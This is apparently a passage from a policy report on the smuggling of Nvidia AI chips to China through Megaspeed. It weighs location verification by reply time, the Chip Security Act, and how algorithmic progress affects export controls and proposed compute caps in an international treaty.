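The $4.6 billion figure comes from trade data that the *Financial Times* obtained, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. All of those imports arrived after American officials had seen the unopened boxes at the same subsidiary. If officials had blocked Speedmatrix within three months of their visit, they could have stopped all of them, whether or not any were bound for China.

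Nobody has published a reliable count of the missing chips. Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer chips at Megaspeed's sites than Bloomberg counted in the company's imports, a gap of 37%. *The Information* estimated that Megaspeed's network moved about 240,000 chips worth over $7 billion, according to Protos' *YouTube beat Wall Street to the Nvidia scandal*. Reuters saw company records of deals worth $13.3 billion, but Sky News Arabia's *سجلات "ميغاسبيد" تكشف معاملات بـ13.3 مليار دولار مع إنفيديا* notes that these included loans, advance payments and overlapping transactions. The records don't show that any hardware reached China.

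Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found rows of server racks with the chips gone, according to NDTV. The finding is suggestive, but it does not show where the chips went.

Nvidia's account of Megaspeed has changed. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia said it had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Counting the chips at a customer's sites cannot rule out diversion unless the total matches the number delivered. By early December, the company said it had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was investigating the possibility. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, returned on 23 November and testified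 to Congress in the first days of December. He conceded that smugglers had got Nvidia chips into China but denied that the company had knowingly helped.

Some chips may also have reached Megaspeed despite Nvidia's sales ban. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025 and asks whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. Nvidia says it blocked Megaspeed and one subsidiary, and that it refuses a sale through a server maker if the server maker names Megaspeed as the customer. The trade data show deliveries up to December 2025, which fits McGuire's claim, but some of them could have been for earlier orders.

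Public blacklisting might have closed such gaps sooner. Investigators can have good reason to avoid alerting a suspect, but that is a weak explanation for the delay after June 2025, when agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the company's offices. According to RedState, a partisan site, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the company listed for months, but "Commerce has the pen". The site also cites a *New York Times* report that the Justice Department had asked Commerce's agents to pause their work. Commerce says its agents followed procedure.

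Under the listing, Megaspeed needs a licence for American technology, and BIS will presume it should refuse. McGuire argues that this will barely affect the company's purchases, because TSMC makes most Nvidia chips in Taiwan and Commerce left out a designation that extends a listing to goods made abroad with American technology. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. This reading seems the stronger one, and it would mean the omission matters mainly for weaker chips. Malaysia has also said it will tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven firms, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

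### Measuring distance by reply time

With location verification, officials could learn much sooner that chips had gone missing. Each modern AI chip contains a unique secret cryptographic key. To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends it an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message with its key and sends it back, and the server records how long the reply took. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay sets an upper limit on its distance from the server.

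Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

A reply in 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. In practice it will be closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore.

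The test can only show that a chip is near a server, because a slow answer may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. The operator would need a server close by to tell a chip in northern Vietnam from one just across the Chinese border. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers near high-risk countries and a central register of where each chip is supposed to be.

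By one estimate, developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million would buy only about four B300 servers at the prices dealers were asking in November 2026. Developers have already built a basic version of the software for the H100.

The method works only when a chip is switched on and connected to a network, so it cannot track chips in transit from the factory to a data centre, which is when most known smuggling happens. A register would partly make up for this by showing which chips were shipped months ago but have never reported from their declared sites. Officials would still learn of a loss after the fact, though probably much sooner than they did with Megaspeed.

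Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that officials, exporters or auditors could put into use within about a year. These are the most relevant to smuggling:

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Already in use for export controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | To some extent |
| Closer checks on customers | Medium | Yes |
| Remote video inspection | Medium | To some extent |
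| On-site inspection | High | Yes |
| Random return of chips | High | No |
| Location by reply time | High | No |

The ratings are the authors' judgement, and nobody has tried two of the three best-rated methods on smugglers. All of the methods can be evaded, and the authors suggest combining them. Reply times could serve as a constant, cheap first check, followed by a video call or a visit when something looks wrong.

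### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already sells chips that can be located in roughly this way. Its Fleet Intelligence service, generally available since May 2026, uses a small program that customers install on their servers. The program sends information about the hardware to Nvidia's cloud, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The service works with Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Only the two newer generations can also prove cryptographically that their components are genuine.

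Nvidia's monitoring software was optional at first. Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, because anyone with something to hide could decline to use it (*Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring it for new cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status. On 30 November, Nvidia said that all "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to install it. Nvidia will also inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

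This requirement covers the kind of company involved in the largest alleged schemes, but it is hard to judge how well it will work because Nvidia has not said when the rule takes effect or what happens to customers who ignore it. The service covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than Megaspeed imported. ChinaTalk estimated the world's AI computing power at 20 million H100e, so the service would cover only about 1% of it even if every tracked chip were a Blackwell.

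Tracking a chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A server in Malaysia can pass every location check while a Chinese company rents it. Enforcing the November 2026 limit on remote access will require audits of what cloud companies provide and to whom. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as moderately effective but untried.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would make voluntary chip tracking mandatory. It would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad, and make chip companies report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

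Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, along with two others on chip exports, to the annual defence package. Congress has passed the package every year for half a century, so the bill is likely to become law soon.

The Chip Security Act's effect will depend on the Commerce Department. The version passed in March allows several kinds of mechanism, including regular on-site audits, and doesn't require chips to be located by reply time. It gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this is too slow and that inspections should be random or at very short notice, not "periodic" as the bill requires. The objection to periodic inspections is a good one, because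 much of an inspection's value comes from surprise. But the bill only sets a minimum, so Commerce could choose random inspections or move faster.

Another bill would bring in more information without more inspectors. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which has passed the Senate but still needs to pass the House, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A $100 million fine would bring a reward of $10 million to $30 million. Smugglers can offer insiders several years' worth of pay, and a reward that large would give the insiders' colleagues a comparable reason to report them.

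### Objections to tracking

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. A few weeks later, Nvidia decided to impose tracking on foreign cloud companies, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least for recent chips. "Untested" is still fair, because nobody has published evidence of how well tracking works against a determined smuggler.

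Security is a more serious concern. Customers may fear that a manufacturer that can locate a chip can also disable it or spy through it, or that hackers could take over the system. Nvidia answers that its program is open source, that customers install it themselves and that it can only read data. The program cannot switch a chip off, which makes tracking safer for customers but less powerful. Nvidia could learn that a chip was running in Shanghai but could not disable it. The information would still be useful, because Nvidia could use the serial number to identify the first buyer and stop supplying them.

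The privacy objection is stronger against Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software than against location checks in general. The software collects data on how heavily customers use their chips, how much power the chips draw and how customers' networks perform. A cloud company may not want its supplier to have that information. A reply-time check needs only the chip's identity and how long it takes to reply, so a regulator could require the check without requiring usage, power or network data.

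Cost is the weakest of the usual objections to the reply-time method, given the figures above. It is a stronger objection to visits and return requests, which need trained people in many countries. More ambitious hardware would take time as well as money. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, several new generations of chips would be on sale. Location checks avoid most of that delay because manufacturers can add them to existing chips with a software update.

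### What enforcement effort grows with

Investigators watch companies, shipments and buildings, and faster chips don't give them more of these to watch. If officials stop one smuggled server in ten, they stop about a tenth of the smuggled computing power, whether the servers contain H100s or B200s. Better hardware alone is therefore not enough reason to expect enforcement to fall behind.

Newer chips make a smuggling scheme harder to discover because moving the same amount of computing power takes fewer shipments. Suppose a ring wants to move 100,000 H100e in loads of 100 servers, and each load has a 2% chance of exposing the ring. With H100 servers, it would need 125 loads and have about a 92% chance of being exposed. With B200 servers, it would need 50 loads, and the chance would fall to about 64%. To restore the original odds, officials would have to raise the chance per load to about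 5%.

They can do this partly because the machines have become larger and more valuable. A 72-chip Blackwell rack has its own serial number, which is how Bloomberg traced the one in Shanghai, and checking one rack covers as many chips as checking nine ordinary servers. Large sites also use a lot of electricity. Ansari notes that utilities already meter it and that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres. Electricity use could show that a site draws far too little power for the chips its owner claims to have, though it cannot show what the machines are calculating.

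A few buyers also dominate the known smuggling, as Epoch AI's list of alleged cases showed. Large schemes may be easier for investigators to find, but even so, closer scrutiny of the few dozen largest buyers in Southeast Asia would cover much of the risk. Nvidia has cut the number of approved Asian firms, which makes that scrutiny easier.

Even so, the number of chips is growing. Nvidia's revenue through Singapore rose 72% in 2025, while Del Sozzo and colleagues find that release prices have risen about 15% a year. If the mix of products stayed the same, those figures imply that buyers received about 50% more chips than in 2024. Random sampling can handle larger fleets with little extra work, but not more owners, because each owner needs a separate sample and background check.

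The H100s and A100s already in use were sold with no requirement to report their location, and new export rules will mostly apply to them only if someone moves them again. Fleet Intelligence doesn't list the A100 generation among the chips it supports. None of these measures will recover the chips that smugglers have already moved into China. Those chips will eventually wear out and fall behind newer ones, but until then they limit what better tracking can achieve.

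### When Washington disagrees with itself

The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, its case against a ring that smuggled H200s to China, on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump said he would allow H200 sales there. The two actions are legally consistent because a licensed sale comes with limits on quantity and use that a smuggler ignores. But they make it harder to persuade Malaysia or Thailand to spend police time on keeping the same chip out of China.

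Departments have also been poorly coordinated. BIS, which has to administer the November 2026 rule, said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Commerce and Justice departments cite their record of 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying action on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

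Within about two weeks of the scandal at Nvidia, Commerce blacklisted a company it had been investigating for roughly two years, and Nvidia imposed tracking that it had treated as optional. Neither step needed new technology or a larger budget. A lack of political attention had evidently limited enforcement more than a lack of money or technology, so enforcement could weaken again once attention moves elsewhere.

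The supply chain can respond much faster than prosecutors, who needed years to close individual smuggling routes through Southeast Asia. In late November, Nvidia ordered manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and direct shipments to all four countries stopped within days.

The halt also hit lawful customers. Much of it was compliance, because most buyers in those countries now need a licence and few can have had time to get one. But banks also stopped lending about $500 million to a Singapore cloud company for a project to serve ByteDance, according to CNA. American firms may also lose out. Indian Defense News' *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) reports that Firmus Grid, a cloud company backed by Nvidia, has planned data centres in Malaysia for OpenAI and agreed to rent capacity in the region to Meta. The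 article describes the halt as temporary and says there is a way to release the held servers, but CNA's sources were unsure whether the halt would end.

BIS now has to decide which of those servers to approve. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers face a February 2027 deadline, but an executive at one cloud company told the *Financial Times* that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply. If BIS reviews applications slowly, customers with large sums at stake will press Washington for exemptions. If it approves them quickly to clear the queue, it will have less time to find out who the buyers are.

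## What smuggling means for how long chip restrictions last

A government that restricts chips could judge its success by whether smuggled computing power stays below a fixed amount, whether it stays a small share of what the leading country has, or whether the restrictions delay a rival from reaching a given capability for long enough to be useful.

Smuggling can stay below a limit set as a share of the world's computing power while exceeding one set as a fixed amount. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power through 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), about 3% of the world's total. If smuggled and total computing power both grew tenfold, the share would still be 3%, but the smuggled amount would be 6.6 million H100e, more than six times a ceiling of one million.

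### When the smuggled share rises

If smuggled computing power and the world's total each grow at a steady rate, then

share after *t* years = starting share × (yearly growth of smuggled compute / yearly growth of total)^*t*

The smuggled share rises only if smuggled computing power grows faster than the total. Two earlier figures give a rough growth rate for the total. Nvidia's revenue through Singapore rose 72% in 2025, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find that performance per dollar improves by 40.8% a year. If worldwide spending grew as fast as that revenue, buyers got about 2.4 times as much new computing power as the year before (1.72 × 1.408). The Singapore figure covers only part of one company's sales, so 2.4 is an assumption.

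The scenarios below start at the end of 2025, with 660,000 H100e smuggled and 22 million worldwide. They assume the worldwide total grows 2.4-fold a year, to about 304 million by the end of 2028, and that no smuggled chips break. In 2025, smugglers moved about 280,000 chips totaling 480,000 H100e.

| What happens from 2026 to 2028 | Smuggled total, end of 2028 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
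| The number of chips smuggled halves every year, and each year's chips are 62% faster | 1.6 million H100e | 0.5% |
| The number stays at 280,000 a year, and each year's chips are 62% faster | 4.7 million H100e | 1.6% |
| Smuggled computing power triples every year, as it did from 2024 to 2025 | 19.4 million H100e | 6.4% |

The middle row shows the effect of better hardware alone. Smugglers move the same number of chips each year, and the smuggled total grows sevenfold in three years, but its share of the world's computing power falls by half because everyone else also gets the better chips and buys more of them. In all three rows the total passes one million during 2026, even where enforcement halves the number of chips smuggled every year.

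The third row is unlikely to hold for long. Smugglers would have to move about 13 million H100e in 2028 alone. Even if prices per unit of computing kept falling at the historical rate, that hardware would cost about $140 billion, more than all of Nvidia's 2025 revenue through Singapore. The shortages that dealers reported in 2026 suggest that the true path lies below the middle row. Epoch AI already thought in April that the break-up of several large operations might reduce smuggling.

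Smuggling's share of China's computing power could move in the opposite direction. ChinaTalk's figures put China's other sources (legal imports, Chinese chips and rented capacity) at about 2.4 million H100e in 2025. If those sources grow 2.4-fold a year, the smuggled chips in the middle row will make up about an eighth of China's total in 2028; if they grow by only 50% a year, the smuggled chips will make up more than a third. A rising share within China may therefore reflect Washington's success in closing the legal routes rather than more successful smuggling.

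### A fixed limit erodes without any smuggling

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Suppose training a certain model takes 100,000 H100e for a few months, and better algorithms cut the requirement to a third each year. Training the same model would take about 33,000 H100e after one year and about 11,000 after two. A limit on chips that once kept the model out of reach would no longer do so, even without smuggling.

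The factor of three is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates. One, from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues, is that the computing needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). Another uses the falling price of running openly available models that score equally well on a test of difficult science questions. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it gives a gain of 3.22 times a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75).

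A third method is to find newer models that match older ones with less training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls the method "quite unreliable" because there were so few cases. The table shows how many H100e a job that takes 100,000 today would need after two years at each estimated rate.

| Method | Slow end | Central | Fast end |
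|---|---|---|---|
| Training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 31,000 H100e | 14,000 H100e | 2,500 H100e |
| Price of running open models | 42,000 H100e | 9,600 H100e | 2,200 H100e |
| Direct comparison of models | 25,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | Less than 1 H100e |

These numbers have less independent support than their frequent repetition suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites a 2024 study for its range of 2 to 6 times a year, almost exactly the interval Ho and colleagues found. The threefold figure common in policy papers comes from the same study.

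Small projects may also gain less from better algorithms than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain over ten years with the gain its experiments imply for tiny training runs, which could be as little as 20-fold. Most of the gain at large scale came from the switch to the transformer architecture that modern language models use. This finding offers little reassurance about small hidden clusters, because the tiny runs used about 10^16 operations, and even a cluster of 16 H100s can do a million times as many in a week.

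Cheaper hardware compounds the effect of better algorithms. At the American price of $550,000 per server, B300s with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. If algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar rises 40.8% a year, the cost of achieving the same result falls by a factor of about 4.2 each year, to roughly $170 million after two years.

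Each rise in the smuggling premium offsets this progress only once. During 2026 the premium went from about 1.2 to at least 5, a factor of 4.2, which cancelled about one year of ordinary progress for buyers who rely on smuggled chips. To cancel another year, the premium would have to reach 21.

### Cheaper computing also helps the leader

A restricted country's progress towards today's best models says little about whether it is catching up, because the leaders are moving too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine hardware and algorithms into one quantity, the performance that a developer gets for a given investment:

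performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

Here *f*ₕ converts money into computing and *f*ₐ converts computing into performance. Both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so a developer with a large budget reaches a new level of performance while others reach its earlier one.

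Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will usually discover new capabilities first and keep an advantage as earlier ones spread, but they list exceptions. If performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, the leader eventually can't improve further and others catch up. A leader can also give away its advantage by releasing a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, which lets anyone use the model without paying to train it.

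More efficient algorithms prevent controls from keeping a particular capability out of reach for good, but they close the gap with the leaders only if restricted developers find better methods or keep them secret for longer. An American company with ten times the chips can use efficient algorithms too. This weakens Chatham House's case that controls alone will largely fail, since one of its main reasons is the fact that developers now improve models through more efficient algorithms as well as more computing power.

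### How many months the smuggled chips are worth

The delay can be estimated with a simple model. A leader trains a model, and a follower has 1/*r* as much computing power. Each year, better algorithms divide the computing that the job needs by *a*, and the follower's own computing power grows by a factor *f*. The follower can do the job once (*a* × *f*)^*t* = *r*, so

delay in years = ln *r* / ln(*a* × *f*)

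By ChinaTalk's figures, the rest of the world had about six times as much AI computing power as China in 2025, even counting what Chinese firms rented abroad. The table uses *r* = 6 and assumes that the follower's computing power grows 2.4-fold a year. The last column shows how much longer the delay would be if the follower lost a third of its chips, because Epoch AI estimates that a third of the computing power physically in China was smuggled.

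| Yearly gain from algorithms (*a*) | Delay | Extra delay without the smuggled third |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 months | 3 months |
| 3 | 11 months | 2.5 months |
| 6 | 8 months | 2 months |

On these assumptions, all the chips smuggled through 2025 gained China two to three months. If the total were 1.6 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's interval, and *a* were 3, the gain would be nearly five months. That is a real setback for American policy, but most of the delay remains.

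The model simplifies by assuming that followers learn the leaders' methods at once, that computing power is the only obstacle, and that each side can pool all its chips, which neither can. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, compared with 11 months in the model. The estimate may be shorter partly because followers can train on the answers of a leader's finished AI model, which spares them some of the work of discovery. If so, smuggling probably also gains them fewer months than the model predicts.

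### A lead can survive leaks that would break a cap

How long export controls delay a rival depends on *r*, the ratio between the leading country's computing power and the rival's. As long as *r* stays the same, so does the delay, however much hardware and algorithms improve. Officials can miss some smuggled chips without shortening the delay if the leading country's computing power grows by at least the same percentage as its rival's.

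A cap on AI development depends on absolute amounts of computing power. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. The institute is a nonprofit that wants to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can make it safe. Scher and colleagues write that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips", not only from their share of the total.

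They calculate how long clusters of various sizes would need for a banned run, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed:

| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues | Share of the 660,000 H100e already smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | 1.5% |
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | Unclear | 0.15% |
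| 100 H100e | 117 days | Quite difficult below this size | 0.015% |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | Challenging | 0.002% |

By this arithmetic, the 74 B300 servers that the Taiwanese group allegedly smuggled into China could finish a banned run in under nine days, so a shipment too small to visibly change the balance between two countries would be enough to break the treaty.

A developer could break the treaty's limit without building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10^24 operations. Nobody knows what amount would be dangerous, but if it is 10^27 with today's methods, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e would need 32 years to reach it, so one such violation would hardly be an emergency.

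Algorithmic progress would quickly reduce that margin. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 32 years would fall to less than five months after four years. The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop from 16 H100e to about 5 after one year and to less than 1 after three. Regulators would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

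Their treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research, and inspectors would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a new algorithm may exist only in someone's notes, without the serial number or power draw that helps inspectors trace a chip. One discovery can also be worth years of ordinary progress. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed.

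*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem by letting an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a new model matches an older one with less computing. That keeps the rule up to date but doesn't make ever smaller clusters any easier to find.

### Registries and control of production

Nearly all plans for an international regime start with a list of chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) includes an international chip registry among its options, and counts diversion and algorithmic progress among the limits of governing AI through hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in stages. First, each advanced chip would get a unique identity, and a registry would track it from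 the factory to its destruction. Custody checks and random audits would come next, then controls built into the chips.

The draft by Scher and colleagues covers smuggling in the most detail. Countries would have 120 days to declare every cluster above the limit, and would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, which would stop anyone from reporting good chips as faulty and selling them. Inspectors would monitor new chips from fabrication onwards, as well as the makers of the fast memory that AI chips need.

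Controlling production is the best way to counter future smuggling, because there are so few places to watch. One company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes about 90% of advanced processors. The treaty would halt production where monitoring proved impossible. If smuggling continued, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips altogether, which would mean losing everything useful those chips could do.

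None of this accounts for chips that have already disappeared. A registry built from sales records would list the shell company that bought a smuggled server, not the firm in Shenzhen that now runs it. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled computing power spans 1.3 million H100 equivalents, so inspectors who found 300,000 in China could not tell whether they had found nearly everything or less than a fifth. Scher and colleagues put the number at 100,000 to 1 million H100s. They propose sting operations, rewards for informants, payments to owners who hand chips in, and surveillance of repair shops.

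China's participation would make the search easier than it is for American investigators today. Buying the chips broke no Chinese law, so many owners have had little reason to hide from their own government. Chinese police could also demand dealers' records. The United States would still have to trust that Beijing was not keeping some of the chips for itself.

The technology for checking compliance is also less advanced than it needs to be. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as chips that measure how much computing they do, are the least mature. Until better tools exist, Scher and colleagues would either rely on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips or have the chips switched off.

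Some plans aim to keep chips only from terrorists and small hostile states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips with fissile material and proposes that governments track the chips and stop smuggling to such groups, while the great powers deter one another through threats of sabotage. Keeping a terrorist group from a fixed dangerous capability is closer to enforcing a cap than to protecting a lead, because the group doesn't need to overtake anyone. It would also have far less money and expertise than a state, so even a cluster of 1,000 H100e would be hard for it to obtain and run.

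### If frontier chips were lawful nowhere

Smugglers today get their servers from a large legal market. Smuggling would be very different if every country banned owning such hardware outside monitored sites.

Supply would shrink most. Front companies could no longer order servers and send them abroad, because factories would either ship every new chip under supervision to a declared facility or stop making chips. Black-market sellers would depend on chips hidden before the ban, theft from monitored sites, and any factory that escaped inspection.

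The draft treaty would also change demand for smuggled chips. Most known buyers in China want to run or adapt models for ordinary business, and they could lawfully do much of that in monitored data centres. A start-up would have little reason to pay a smuggler for a machine it could not mention to customers. Most of the remaining buyers would want to do what the treaty forbids, and a few might be governments.

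Those buyers might pay almost anything, because there would be no legal alternative for a banned training run to limit the price. Without a free-market price for comparison, the premium would be meaningless. High prices would tempt insiders at monitored sites to sell chips, much as they now tempt sales managers. The most dangerous source of chips might be a state's own undeclared stock, which it could use without buying from anyone.

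Scher and colleagues would also ban research into faster AI chips, so newly smuggled chips would be no more powerful than earlier ones. The argument that better hardware defeats restrictions would then mostly not apply. The danger would come from better algorithms and from old chips, which could last longer than people expect. Owners now replace chips after a few years largely because better ones are available. Yearly losses to faults can be below 1%, though a hidden site without spare parts would probably lose more. Even with losses of 10% a year, about 390,000 of 660,000 H100e would remain after five years.

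A ban would work best if it began before many more chips went missing. In the middle scenario above, smugglers would add about 4 million H100e by the end of 2028, and inspectors would later have to find all of them.

### Do the controls still hold China back?

The figures support the view that current export controls still constrain China despite leaks. By ChinaTalk's count, China had about 14% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, including smuggled and rented chips. Smuggling shortened the delay implied by the gap in computing power by perhaps a quarter. The 2026 shortages, and the postponed models that Chinese developers reported after the November rule, are what we would expect if computing power were scarce. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

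It objects that the race is increasingly about spreading AI through the economy, not only about producing the best model. But widespread use also requires chips. If spreading AI matters more than producing the best model, controls on total computing power may also matter more, and the H20, which runs finished models well, becomes a bigger gap in those controls than smuggling.

A more pessimistic view is that the controls gain a few years, but the value of that time keeps falling. Ball (2025) comes close to this view in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that an expensive capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, so a threshold set at today's frontier soon covers many ordinary models. His figure is higher than the 4.2-fold fall in cost that this report uses, but it is within the range of the evidence.

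"A few years" looks too long for any single capability. In the delay model, with *a* at 3, a leader would need more than 370 times a rival's computing power to hold it back by three years. With six times the rival's computing power, the leader gets about 11 months. Those months do not necessarily lose their value, because while the ratio lasts, the leader gets a similar head start on each new capability. It can use that time to prepare defences before the capability spreads, as Pilz and colleagues recommend.

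Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the delay. If the yearly gain rose from 3 to 10, for instance because AI systems did much of the research, the delay would fall from 11 months to about 7. A change in the ratio of computing power could matter more. If China's computing power rose from a sixth to a third of the rest of the world's, the delay would fall to less than 7 months even if algorithmic progress did not speed up.

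### Could controls defeat themselves through Chinese chipmaking?

If Jensen Huang is right that restrictions speed up the growth of Nvidia's Chinese competitors, the controls could eventually increase the chip supply they were meant to limit. Chinese-made chips provided about 900,000 H100e in 2025, a little under a third of China's total. Chips from all sources gave China 14% of the world's computing power that year. For Chinese-made chips alone to match that share, their combined computing power would have to triple every year for five years while the world's grew 2.4-fold a year. That is unlikely in the near term because SMIC is having trouble expanding.

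A smaller acceleration could still matter, because growth compounds. If the total computing power of Chinese chips would have doubled every year without the controls but grows 2.2-fold with them, China would have about 18 million more H100e of its own chips after five years. Allowing sales of 880,000 H200s a year, as many as Washington approved in the first half of 2026, would have added only 4.4 million over the same period, so the controls would leave China with more computing power than the sales would have.

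But if the allowed sales had grown 2.4-fold a year, along with the world's computing power, China would have gained about 49 million, and the controls would have worked. Whether they work depends on how much of China's chipmaking effort Beijing would have demanded without them. For the next two or three years, the controls almost certainly deny China more computing power than they cause it to produce, but nobody has good enough evidence to say whether that will be true later.

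A strong Chinese chip industry would be a bigger problem for a cap than for a lead. Ansari warns that hardware-based governance is practical only while a few companies dominate production, and that this period may end before the necessary tools are ready. China could join a treaty and admit inspectors to its factories, but if it refused or later withdrew, it could supply hidden data centres with its own chips instead of smuggled ones.
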